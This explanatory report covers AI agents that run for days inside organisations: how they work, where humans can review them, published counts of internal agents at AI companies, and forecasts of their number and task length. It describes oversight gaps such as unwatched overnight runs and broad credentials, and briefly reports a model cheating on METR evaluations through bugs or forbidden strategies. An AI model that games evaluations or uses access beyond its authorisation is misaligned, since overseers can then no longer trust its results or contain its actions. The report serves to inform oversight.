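# AI agents that work for days inside organisations: how many there are and how far people can oversee them

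## What is a multi-day agent, and what does it have access to?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or company software. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a chatbot stops after answering a message, an agent takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, and may continue for minutes, hours or days. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write software, and the companies that train the models also use agents in research on their next models.

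A run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the instruction to the end. A multi-day agent is one whose run lasts longer than a day. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and results during a run. Some companies call it a transcript.

### A model in a loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model and two layers of software, the harness and the scaffold. The model plans. The harness turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and services, including memory. Together they produce a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. On this definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, however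 capable its model. The report cautions that words like "planning" describe a pattern of output and do not imply human-like understanding.

At each step, the model can use only the text that fits in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. Several days of command outputs, error messages and files far exceed that limit. When the window is nearly full, the harness typically has the model write a summary, drops the older text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Alternatively, the agent can keep notes in files, which a fresh copy of the model reads before it takes over. In both cases, the rest of the run depends on what the summary or notes retained, so a restriction from the first hour may be missing on the second day unless the harness loads it again. The stored trajectory can still hold the full text, since it sits outside the model.

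An agent can also start other agents. It writes an instruction for a sub-agent, which works in its own context window and returns a report. This saves space in the main agent's window and lets several tasks run at once. The report is then the only account of the sub-agent's work available to the main agent and to anyone who reads only the main agent's trajectory.

### One task from instruction to merged code

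Suppose that at ten on a Monday morning an engineer at an AI company instructs an agent to speed up the part of a training program that loads data, without changing the program's results. She types this into a command-line window. The agent works under her account, so it has the use of her credentials: the passwords, keys and tokens that other computer systems accept as proof of permission. (A more cautious company would give the agent an account of its own, with narrower rights.)

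The agent first copies what it needs from the repository, the shared store of the company's code and its history, into a sandbox. The sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The agent then starts two sub-agents, one to look for slow steps in the code and one to search the team's chat and internal documents for earlier attempts at the same job. By evening the agent has a rewritten version of the code that passes the tests in the sandbox.

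Those tests cannot show whether the change helps at full scale, so the agent sends a job to the cluster, the pool of specialised processors on which the company trains its models. To do this, it needs a credential and a budget of computing time. The job runs overnight and crashes. On Tuesday the agent reads the logs, fixes the fault and submits the job again. Later that day its context window fills and the harness compacts it. The agent asks in the team's chat about a setting that the documents leave unclear, and a colleague answers. On Wednesday the second job finishes with good results. The agent opens a merge request, a proposal to make its changes part of the shared code. Automatic tests run, and another engineer reads the changed lines and merges them that afternoon. From then on, everyone who trains a model with that program runs the agent's code.

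The case is invented, and a real agent might well fail somewhere along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of agents in the company's own research, gives the developer's own estimates of how often agents succeeded without help: 79% of the time in tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% in those that involved launching them, and 25% in those that involved code in the systems that serve models to users.

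An agent's permissions are what it is technically able and allowed to read, change or start. This agent could read the repository, the documents and the chat, change code, post messages, and start sub-agents and cluster jobs. An agent can also be able to reach systems it isn't authorised to use. The engineer's credentials probably open systems that have nothing to do with data loading, and the agent can reach those too unless someone has blocked its access. The sandbox provides only limited protection because the task required openings in it for the repository, the chat and the cluster. Without them, the agent could only have produced an untested draft.

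### What changes when the user is the company itself

The engineer's agent is an example of internal deployment, which means using an AI system inside the organisation that builds or operates it rather than releasing it to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only within the organisation that developed them, as does *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Both papers say that internal deployment differs from public release in how the system is configured, what access people and other systems have to it, and how the company uses it.

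AI companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The company can also let an internal system do things it never lets a customer's chatbot do, such as read proprietary code, write to experimental code and launch training runs.

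Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, but employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. Other AI systems may also call on it with little human involvement. An employee with such access could cause the system to do harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

Agents are also used for high-stakes work: analysing detailed data on users, working on business strategy, and doing AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Mistakes that agents make in AI research can carry over into later models, including those released to the public.

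Nobody outside the companies can tell how common each of these arrangements is. Kwon and Casper use examples to argue what internal deployment "can" permit, but they do not count systems. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether companies run internal systems with minimal scrutiny. The differences also do not all apply to every agent under the wider definition. For example, a bank that runs a purchased coding agent on its own servers will normally have the vendor's public configuration, including its safeguards, but the agent's access to the bank's systems may be as privileged, and the stakes as high, as at an AI company.

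### Clock time, human working time and the number of agents

The engineer's run lasted 53 hours, from Monday at ten to Wednesday at three, and much of that was spent waiting for the cluster. If the same job would have taken her twelve hours at her desk, its human working time is twelve hours. At the busiest moment, three agents were running at once, the main one and its two sub-agents. Claims about "long-running agents" may refer to any of these quantities, and readers can't work out any one of them from the others.

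Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Anthropic's late-2025 claim that Claude could work unattended for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat application. This figure is clock time, so it measures how long the agent can keep working, but not how long a programmer would have taken or how often such an attempt succeeds.

Some units combine the number of agents with how long each one runs. OpenAI counts "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous AI work, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI reported a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. The second figure is about 46 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. It could describe two agents that never stop or 46 that work for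 an hour each.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure based on human working time, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it keeps its readings. For most of the tasks it paid specialists to do the work and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. With the logarithm of length as the variable,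 such a curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human working time of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits into independent pieces. The human times assume a capable newcomer with little background on the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

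On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a reading of at least 16 hours at 50% success. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, was already imprecise, at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. In June, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it succeeded through bugs or forbidden strategies. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness.

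*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks to METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the result for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as tasks that take a person about one work week, with that length doubling every 3.6 months. That would be more than twice the May figure of "at least 16 hours". The newer figure is less firm, because it comes at second hand and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most of the older tasks.

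Both describe self-contained tasks, most of which a computer can score. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work also looks harder for agents. In October, agents at OpenAI succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time therefore seems to be a few hours, well short of a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from this kind of data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research. The comparison is less exact than he suggests, because staff choose which tasks to delegate and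 may delegate harder ones as the models improve. Still, a long METR horizon is weak evidence that an agent can do a week of someone's actual job unaided.

### Where a person can step in

In human review, a person checks an agent's actions or output, before or after they take effect. In the engineer's case, someone could have done this at several points.

The harness could have paused before the first cluster job until she confirmed it. Approval before an action is the only form of oversight that stops a harmful step by default, because the step doesn't run until she approves it. She could instead have supervised the agent live on Monday afternoon, following its actions as they appeared and interrupting when one looked wrong. Live supervision works only while she is watching and if she reacts in time, and the cluster job ran overnight.

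When her colleague read the merge request, he was reviewing the finished output. He saw the changed lines and the test results, but not what the agent had opened in the chat archive or which credentials it had used on the cluster. To check those actions, someone has to read the trajectory. In a safety review, staff whose job is to look for harmful or unauthorised behaviour read trajectories afterwards. They may start with those marked as suspicious by an AI monitor, a separate model that reads the trajectories first. A safety review cannot prevent the actions it finds, because they have already taken effect, but it can lead to repairs and to tighter permissions for the next run.

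People in the field often summarise these kinds of oversight in two phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the agent needs her approval to proceed, and "on the loop" when the agent proceeds by itself while she supervises it live and can intervene. The colleague who reads the merge request is in the loop only for the merge, since everything the agent did between Monday and Wednesday went ahead without him. A safety reviewer who opens the trajectory on Friday is neither in the loop nor on the loop for that run.

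The same person can move between being in the loop and on the loop by changing a setting, because many harnesses let a user approve a whole class of actions in advance. If the engineer gets tired of confirming cluster jobs and tells the harness to stop asking, she is then on the loop. Once she goes home for the night, nobody is monitoring the agent.

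## How many agents work inside organisations today, and for how long?

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. The company published this number on 17 September in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, along with an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. OpenAI published figures in a different unit in November, and each company chose what to count.

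### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

The figure counts agents at work at a given moment, not runs started that day or month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it also covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so any agents on the company's other systems would be additional. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* omits this limit and gives "over 30,000" for the whole company.

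The count also depends on how a company treats sub-agents. A company would report three agents for the data-loading job if it counted every sub-agent, but one if it counted instructions from people. The published accounts do not specify which method Anthropic used.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), says that frontier AI companies acknowledge having tens of thousands of agents deployed internally at any given time. The only count it cites for this is from one company, Anthropic.

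### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale of automation levels from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions in between and fit the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", it does most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. An AL5 system would find a problem, then plan, develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

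By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. That 26% is included in the more than 90% of the work that was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5. The data-loading job would probably rate as AL4, because the engineer gave one broad instruction and a colleague approved the result.

People still supervise and approve at AL4, so the 26% does not support the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that companies increasingly hand off high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to agents. Later in the same study, they write that people set the overall direction and control the consequential go/no-go decisions. They argue more convincingly that the index, as a company-wide average, can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task, as long as people stay involved in most of the company's other work.

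Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so the result depends on what staff wrote down about their work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

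### Who writes the code?

The share of code written by AI is a simpler measure. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Pistillo and colleagues quote a newer company figure of more than 90% as of November 2026.

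The percentage counts code regardless of its value, and AI makes code easy to produce, so it doesn't show that agents now do nine tenths of the engineering. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this guess was also somewhat high.

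A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a lower guess. Its author expected engineers to be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would be worth very little. Neither guess rests on a controlled comparison. The share of code written by AI will become less informative because it has little room left to rise.

### OpenAI's agent workdays

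OpenAI reports agent time in eight-hour workdays rather than the number of agents, and its latest figure is 5.7. Accounts of the November report differ on what this figure is measured against. Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. For a researcher who works five days a week, the second figure equals about 8 agent workdays per day worked.

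The choice also affects the growth rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour in mid-August. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. Going from 3.1 to 5.7 is a rise of 84% in about two months. If the August figure is per day worked and the later one is per calendar day, the real rise is nearer 160%.

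Use is also very uneven. OpenAI reports that, at the prices it charges outside customers, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile. This gap of almost ten to one suggests that a minority of heavy users pulls up the average of 5.7 agent workdays and that the typical researcher uses fewer, although cost is an imperfect guide to agent time because some models can cost much more per hour than others.

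Those users also run many agents at once. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers had run at least four simultaneously and over a tenth had run at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The figure for four or more must refer to peaks, as Infobae specifies, because four agents running around the clock would make 12 agent workdays a day, and if two thirds of researchers did that, the average would be at least 8. OpenAI included sub-agents when it counted concurrent sessions for its September report, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, so a researcher could reach four with a single instruction.

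### Two very large runs

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, is whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids move always stay smooth. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 10,000 coordinated agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

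If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 agent workdays by OpenAI's measure. Each would have produced 13 million tokens, about 41 per second. That is a plausible speed for a large model, so unlike the data-loading agent, these agents can't have spent much of that time waiting.

Pistillo and colleagues call the solution "machine-verified", which normally means that a proof-checking program has accepted every logical step. People still have to judge whether the statement it checked is the prize problem. Neither Pistillo and colleagues nor The Tribune report confirmation by mathematicians outside OpenAI, so for now the solution is best treated as the company's claim. The figure for the size of the run also comes from OpenAI, but it doesn't depend on whether the proof is right.

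The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, took longer. Porting a program means rewriting it for another programming language or computing environment. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, completed the port in 11 days with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. A workflow is a planned series of steps that can involve one agent or many, so nobody can work out from the 50 workflows how many agents took part. Although the project lasted 11 days, an individual agent may have worked for only a few hours before another took over.

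A smaller research project at Anthropic shows the same difficulty. The company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over "800 cumulative hours", and using about $18,000 of computing, the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The 800 hours are a total for agents working in parallel, so they don't show how long the project lasted. One agent would take 33 days to work that many hours, while twenty agents would take less than two days.

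### Runs of two days at an advertising group

Outside the AI companies, there are fewer figures and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Monks, the digital marketing business of the advertising group S4 Capital, lets some agents run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and its larger projects take several days. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* attributes this to Wesley ter Haar, the firm's chief AI and revenue officer.

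Most of the work is coding on the agency's own software. Staff write the requirements before a run starts. Several agents then divide the job, test their code against the requirements and review each other's work. A few months earlier, developers had to write detailed instructions for how the agents should split tasks and exchange work, but ter Haar says current models arrange this themselves. He also says that agents worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes, but this is his impression, and Digiday offers no test of it. The run lengths are easier to believe because anyone at the firm can time them.

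Monks is now adapting the same set-up to social media marketing, where agents wait for an event, such as a new trend or a batch of comments, and then respond. Such an agent could be switched on for months but work for only a few minutes a day. Some of the firm's clients want a registry of every agent, where they can switch each one on or off and track its spending. Ter Haar says that the more modern clients are beginning to understand the pool of agents that is "probably happening in their organization". If he is right, some firms could not say how many agents they have.

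Surveys cover many more firms, but they measure how many firms use agents rather than how many agents each firm runs. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning extending their use beyond trials. A firm with a dozen agents that answer routine queries and a firm with thousands that write software could both be in that 40%. The result shows that large firms commonly use agents, but not that they run them for days.

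### How long does a typical run last?

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, which runs from a user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic reports that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes and that the median was much shorter.

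A run can contain many turns, so this doesn't rule out long runs in which a person answers a question every half hour. The study compares its result with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and turns have probably become longer since. It also measured what happens when people are around to interrupt, so it is a poor guide to agents left alone overnight.

Anthropic's later figures allow a rough estimate for its own staff. An AI monitor there flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Thirty thousand agents at work around the clock put in 30,000 × 168 hours, about 5 million agent-hours a week. Dividing the hours by the transcripts gives the average length:

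5 million hours / 50 to 100 million transcripts ≈ 3 to 6 minutes

This assumes that the 30,000 is an average that includes nights and weekends, that the two figures cover the same agents, and that each run leaves one transcript. The last assumption is the weakest, because a two-day job might leave hundreds of short transcripts if every sub-agent has its own.

Even if the estimate is right, there could still be many long runs. Suppose that one run in a thousand lasts 48 hours and the other 999 last three minutes each. The average is then just under six minutes, but the long run takes up about half of the agents' total working time, so at any given moment about half of the agents at work would, on average, be on a two-day run. Neither company's headline figures include the share of runs that last longer than a day, which would show how common multi-day agents are.

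### Why the counts don't compare

Converting Anthropic's figure into OpenAI's unit illustrates the problem. If 30,000 agents work without a break, they put in 90,000 agent workdays a day. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, OpenAI would need almost 16,000 researchers to match that.

Anthropic may use agents more heavily, but its figure covers engineering as well as research, while OpenAI's covers only the research organisation. The two companies may also count idle agents differently. Pistillo and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Whether the 30,000 includes such sessions is undisclosed. If it does, only about 6,000 agents are active at any moment and the 16,000 researchers fall to about 3,200, which changes the comparison fivefold.

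Public data have the same problem with units. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 225.8 million contributions by coding agents on public GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, up to 1 December 2026, and attributed 83% of them to Claude Code. It counted OpenAI's Codex by pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests), but Replit Agent, another product, by the save points it creates automatically after each prompt. Amplifying says the totals should be read only as a sign of how concentrated the market is. The totals also exclude private code, where most agents inside companies work.

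Outsiders have no data of their own on the companies' internal use of agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how companies use AI, and proposes a common set of metrics.

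METR has come closest to an outside check. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data and staff, and in November METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of models' progress, and interviews. He did not mention the agent count or the automation ratings, and he acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Nobody outside appears to have checked the 30,000, the 26%, OpenAI's 5.7 or either company's account of its largest runs. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that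 of its employees, which would let them count the agents themselves.

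## How many agents are projected, and how long will they run?

Forecasts of how long agents will work usually extrapolate from METR's time horizon. Forecasts of how many there will be start from computing power, company plans or the market for business software. They range from hundreds of thousands at one company to more than a billion worldwide, and much of that range exists because forecasters count different things as agents.

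### Extending the time horizon

If a horizon of h₀ hours doubles every d months, then after m months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

In March 2026, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 50% success, at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, by March 2027 if it doubles every four months, but only about 52 hours, or a little over one week, if it doubles every seven. Anthropic treats seven months as the older trend and four as the current one, and says that if the current trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

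The growth rate depends on which models one compares. In Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year, which is faster than doubling every four months, and eightfold in the second, which matches that rate.

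*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would turn 16 hours into 160 within a year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can quickly multiply a small budget for this training, but a large one can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing.

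If the horizon doubled every four months after the Mythos reading, it would reach 45 to 64 hours by the autumn of 2026, six to eight months later, compared with 29 to 35 hours if it doubled every seven months. Faisal reported a horizon of about one work week for recent models, which falls between these two ranges. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

The starting point is also uncertain, because the test was close to saturated and gave no firm upper limit. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every later figure doubles, so on the four-month trend each horizon would be reached four months earlier. An error in the doubling time would distort the projections more, because it compounds.

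Because the test is saturated, some forecasters use another measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and converts Mythos's gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into 2.86 further doublings. That gives Mythos a time horizon of 87 hours, and another year of doubling every four months would bring it to almost 700. The conversion assumes that the relationship between the index and the time horizon holds beyond the range where it has been measured. The 87-hour estimate was probably too high, since on METR's newer tasks, later models have time horizons of about a week.

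Even if the 128-hour horizon is accurate, agents would fail at half of the tasks that take a person three weeks. They are reliable only on much shorter tasks. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, METR's Joel Becker showed that Sonnet 3.7 succeeded at essentially all tasks only if they took a person no more than about four minutes. Anthropic puts the same model's 50% horizon at about an hour and a half, more than 20 times as long. If that ratio held, a model with a 128-hour horizon would be reliable on tasks of up to about six hours.

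The clock time of a run also depends on the agent's speed. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 128-hour task takes it about 26 hours, plus any time spent waiting for jobs on the cluster or answers from colleagues. So the horizon could reach three weeks of human work while a typical run on such a task still lasted little more than a day.

### Dividing computing power by what one agent uses

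To estimate how many agents a company could run at once, one can divide its available computing power by what a single agent needs:

N = (C × f × u) / (r × k)

C is the peak number of calculations per second that the company's chips can do, f is the share of the chips assigned to agents, and u is the fraction of peak speed that those chips reach in practice. An agent produces r tokens per second, and each token takes k calculations. A common approximation for k is twice the number of model parameters (adjustable numerical settings) active for each token.

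In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, r was about 41 tokens per second for each agent. The other inputs are guesses, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each agent then needs about 8 trillion calculations per second. A modern AI chip has a peak of roughly 1,000 trillion calculations per second, and if it reaches a tenth of that while generating text, it can serve about 12 agents. The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run would then have needed about 800 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could run 1.2 million agents.

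A model ten times as large would cut this to 120,000. The formula also leaves out the compute needed for reading, which can be large for an agent that reads long files and logs. But agents that spend most of their time waiting need fewer tokens. If sessions are idle 80% of the time, as Anthropic says its Claude sessions are, the same chips can support five times as many.

For research agents, f can't be close to one. The agent in the data-loading example needed the cluster for its test jobs, so a company that used every chip to run agents would leave them no chips for experiments. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of agents, and a company would probably want far fewer.

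Cost also limits how many agents a company can run. The computing for Anthropic's weak-supervision project works out at $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents running continuously would cost $5.9 billion a year, and 200,000 would cost $39 billion. The actual cost of the 30,000 is probably lower, because many of them may be idle and few do work that demanding. But a company can't run ten times as many agents without spending a great deal more or making each one much cheaper.

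### What the companies expect

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI does not say in the statement how many copies of the model would run. Pistillo and colleagues say frontier companies expect complete handoff, with no person directing, reviewing or authorising the work, between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's goal is narrower, since a company could have an AI researcher and still keep people in charge of what it works on.

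Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's own automation data. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The timing depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the published figures, under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, reaches 100% around February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same figures passes 90% by February 2027. Two figures are too few to favour either curve, and neither curve shows how hard the last few per cent will be.

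*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay of June 2026, describes three possible futures. In the first, growth in AI capabilities stalls, perhaps because scaling up today's training methods doesn't produce good research judgment, or because chips, grid capacity or connections between processors run short. Existing models still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, with each employee on top of "a pyramid of agents". Anthropic considers this future unlikely because it has not yet seen any of its capability measures level off.

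In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people still choose directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this second future. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, computing supply limits the pace of progress, and people mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic gives no dates or agent numbers for any of the three.

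If one agent workday replaced one human workday, the 100-person company would need roughly 900 agent workdays a day in the first future and 9,900 to 99,900 in the second. At OpenAI's current rate of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, 100 researchers would have 570. But OpenAI doesn't claim that an agent workday replaces a human one, and its agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two hours or longer. If it took three agent workdays to replace one human workday, the company would need three times as many.

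A multiple of 100 to 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with people keeping an important share of the work. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the gain couldn't exceed 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the work it does. If people keep 10% of the original work, the limit is tenfold. For a hundredfold gain they can keep at most 1%, and for a thousandfold gain at most 0.1%. For each week of work a person did before AI, choosing directions and judging results would then have to take only minutes, unless the company lowers its standards for checking or finds a quicker way to do it. This makes the first future easier to believe, although it also requires people to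 give up nine tenths of what they do now.

### The copies in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, gives agent numbers for a fictional company. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of its coding model, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a successor that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. The scenario's numbers are based on a forecast of computing power, so they have the same uncertainties as the formula above.

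In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, the 200,000 copies would arrive around March 2028 instead. They couldn't grade the number of copies, because the scenario gives it only for 2027.

Recent growth in use is faster. OpenAI's agent time per unit of human labour rose by at least 84% in two months. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents multiplied at that rate from August 2026, there would be about 250,000 of them by March 2027. Two months of data from one company is weak evidence for a forecast about another, and the cost of 250,000 agents makes it doubtful that the rate could last. But 200,000 agents at a single company in 2027 no longer seems far-fetched. They might not be able to do what the scenario describes, though,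 because its copies are faster and far more capable than the agents Anthropic counted.

### A billion agents

The largest forecasts come from the software market. In May 2025 the research firm IDC predicted 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. Microsoft, which sells software for building and managing agents, sponsored the forecast and has repeated it in its marketing. Microsoft's product documents use the word "agent" for anything from a helper that answers questions about a set of files to a system that works by itself. Many such helpers don't plan and act in a loop, so they would not be agents in the sense used here. The forecast might still count each one, even if an office worker sets up three and asks each only one question a day.

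Electricity use suggests that few of the 1.3 billion agents could be working intensively at once. An AI chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and supporting equipment. At 12 agents per chip, each agent needs a little over 100 watts, so 1.3 billion running at the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents would need about 150 gigawatts, around a third of average US electricity demand. The assumptions are crude, but a forecast of this size makes sense only if most of the agents use small models or are idle nearly all day. The forecast doesn't show how many will run for days.

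### Is the horizon growing on real work?

Naam objects to the benchmark trend because, in his reading, the 80% horizon (the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time) has stayed at about 15 minutes on OpenAI's real research tasks. If he is right, a company that extends the benchmark trend to 128 hours learns very little about what it can safely leave an agent to do.

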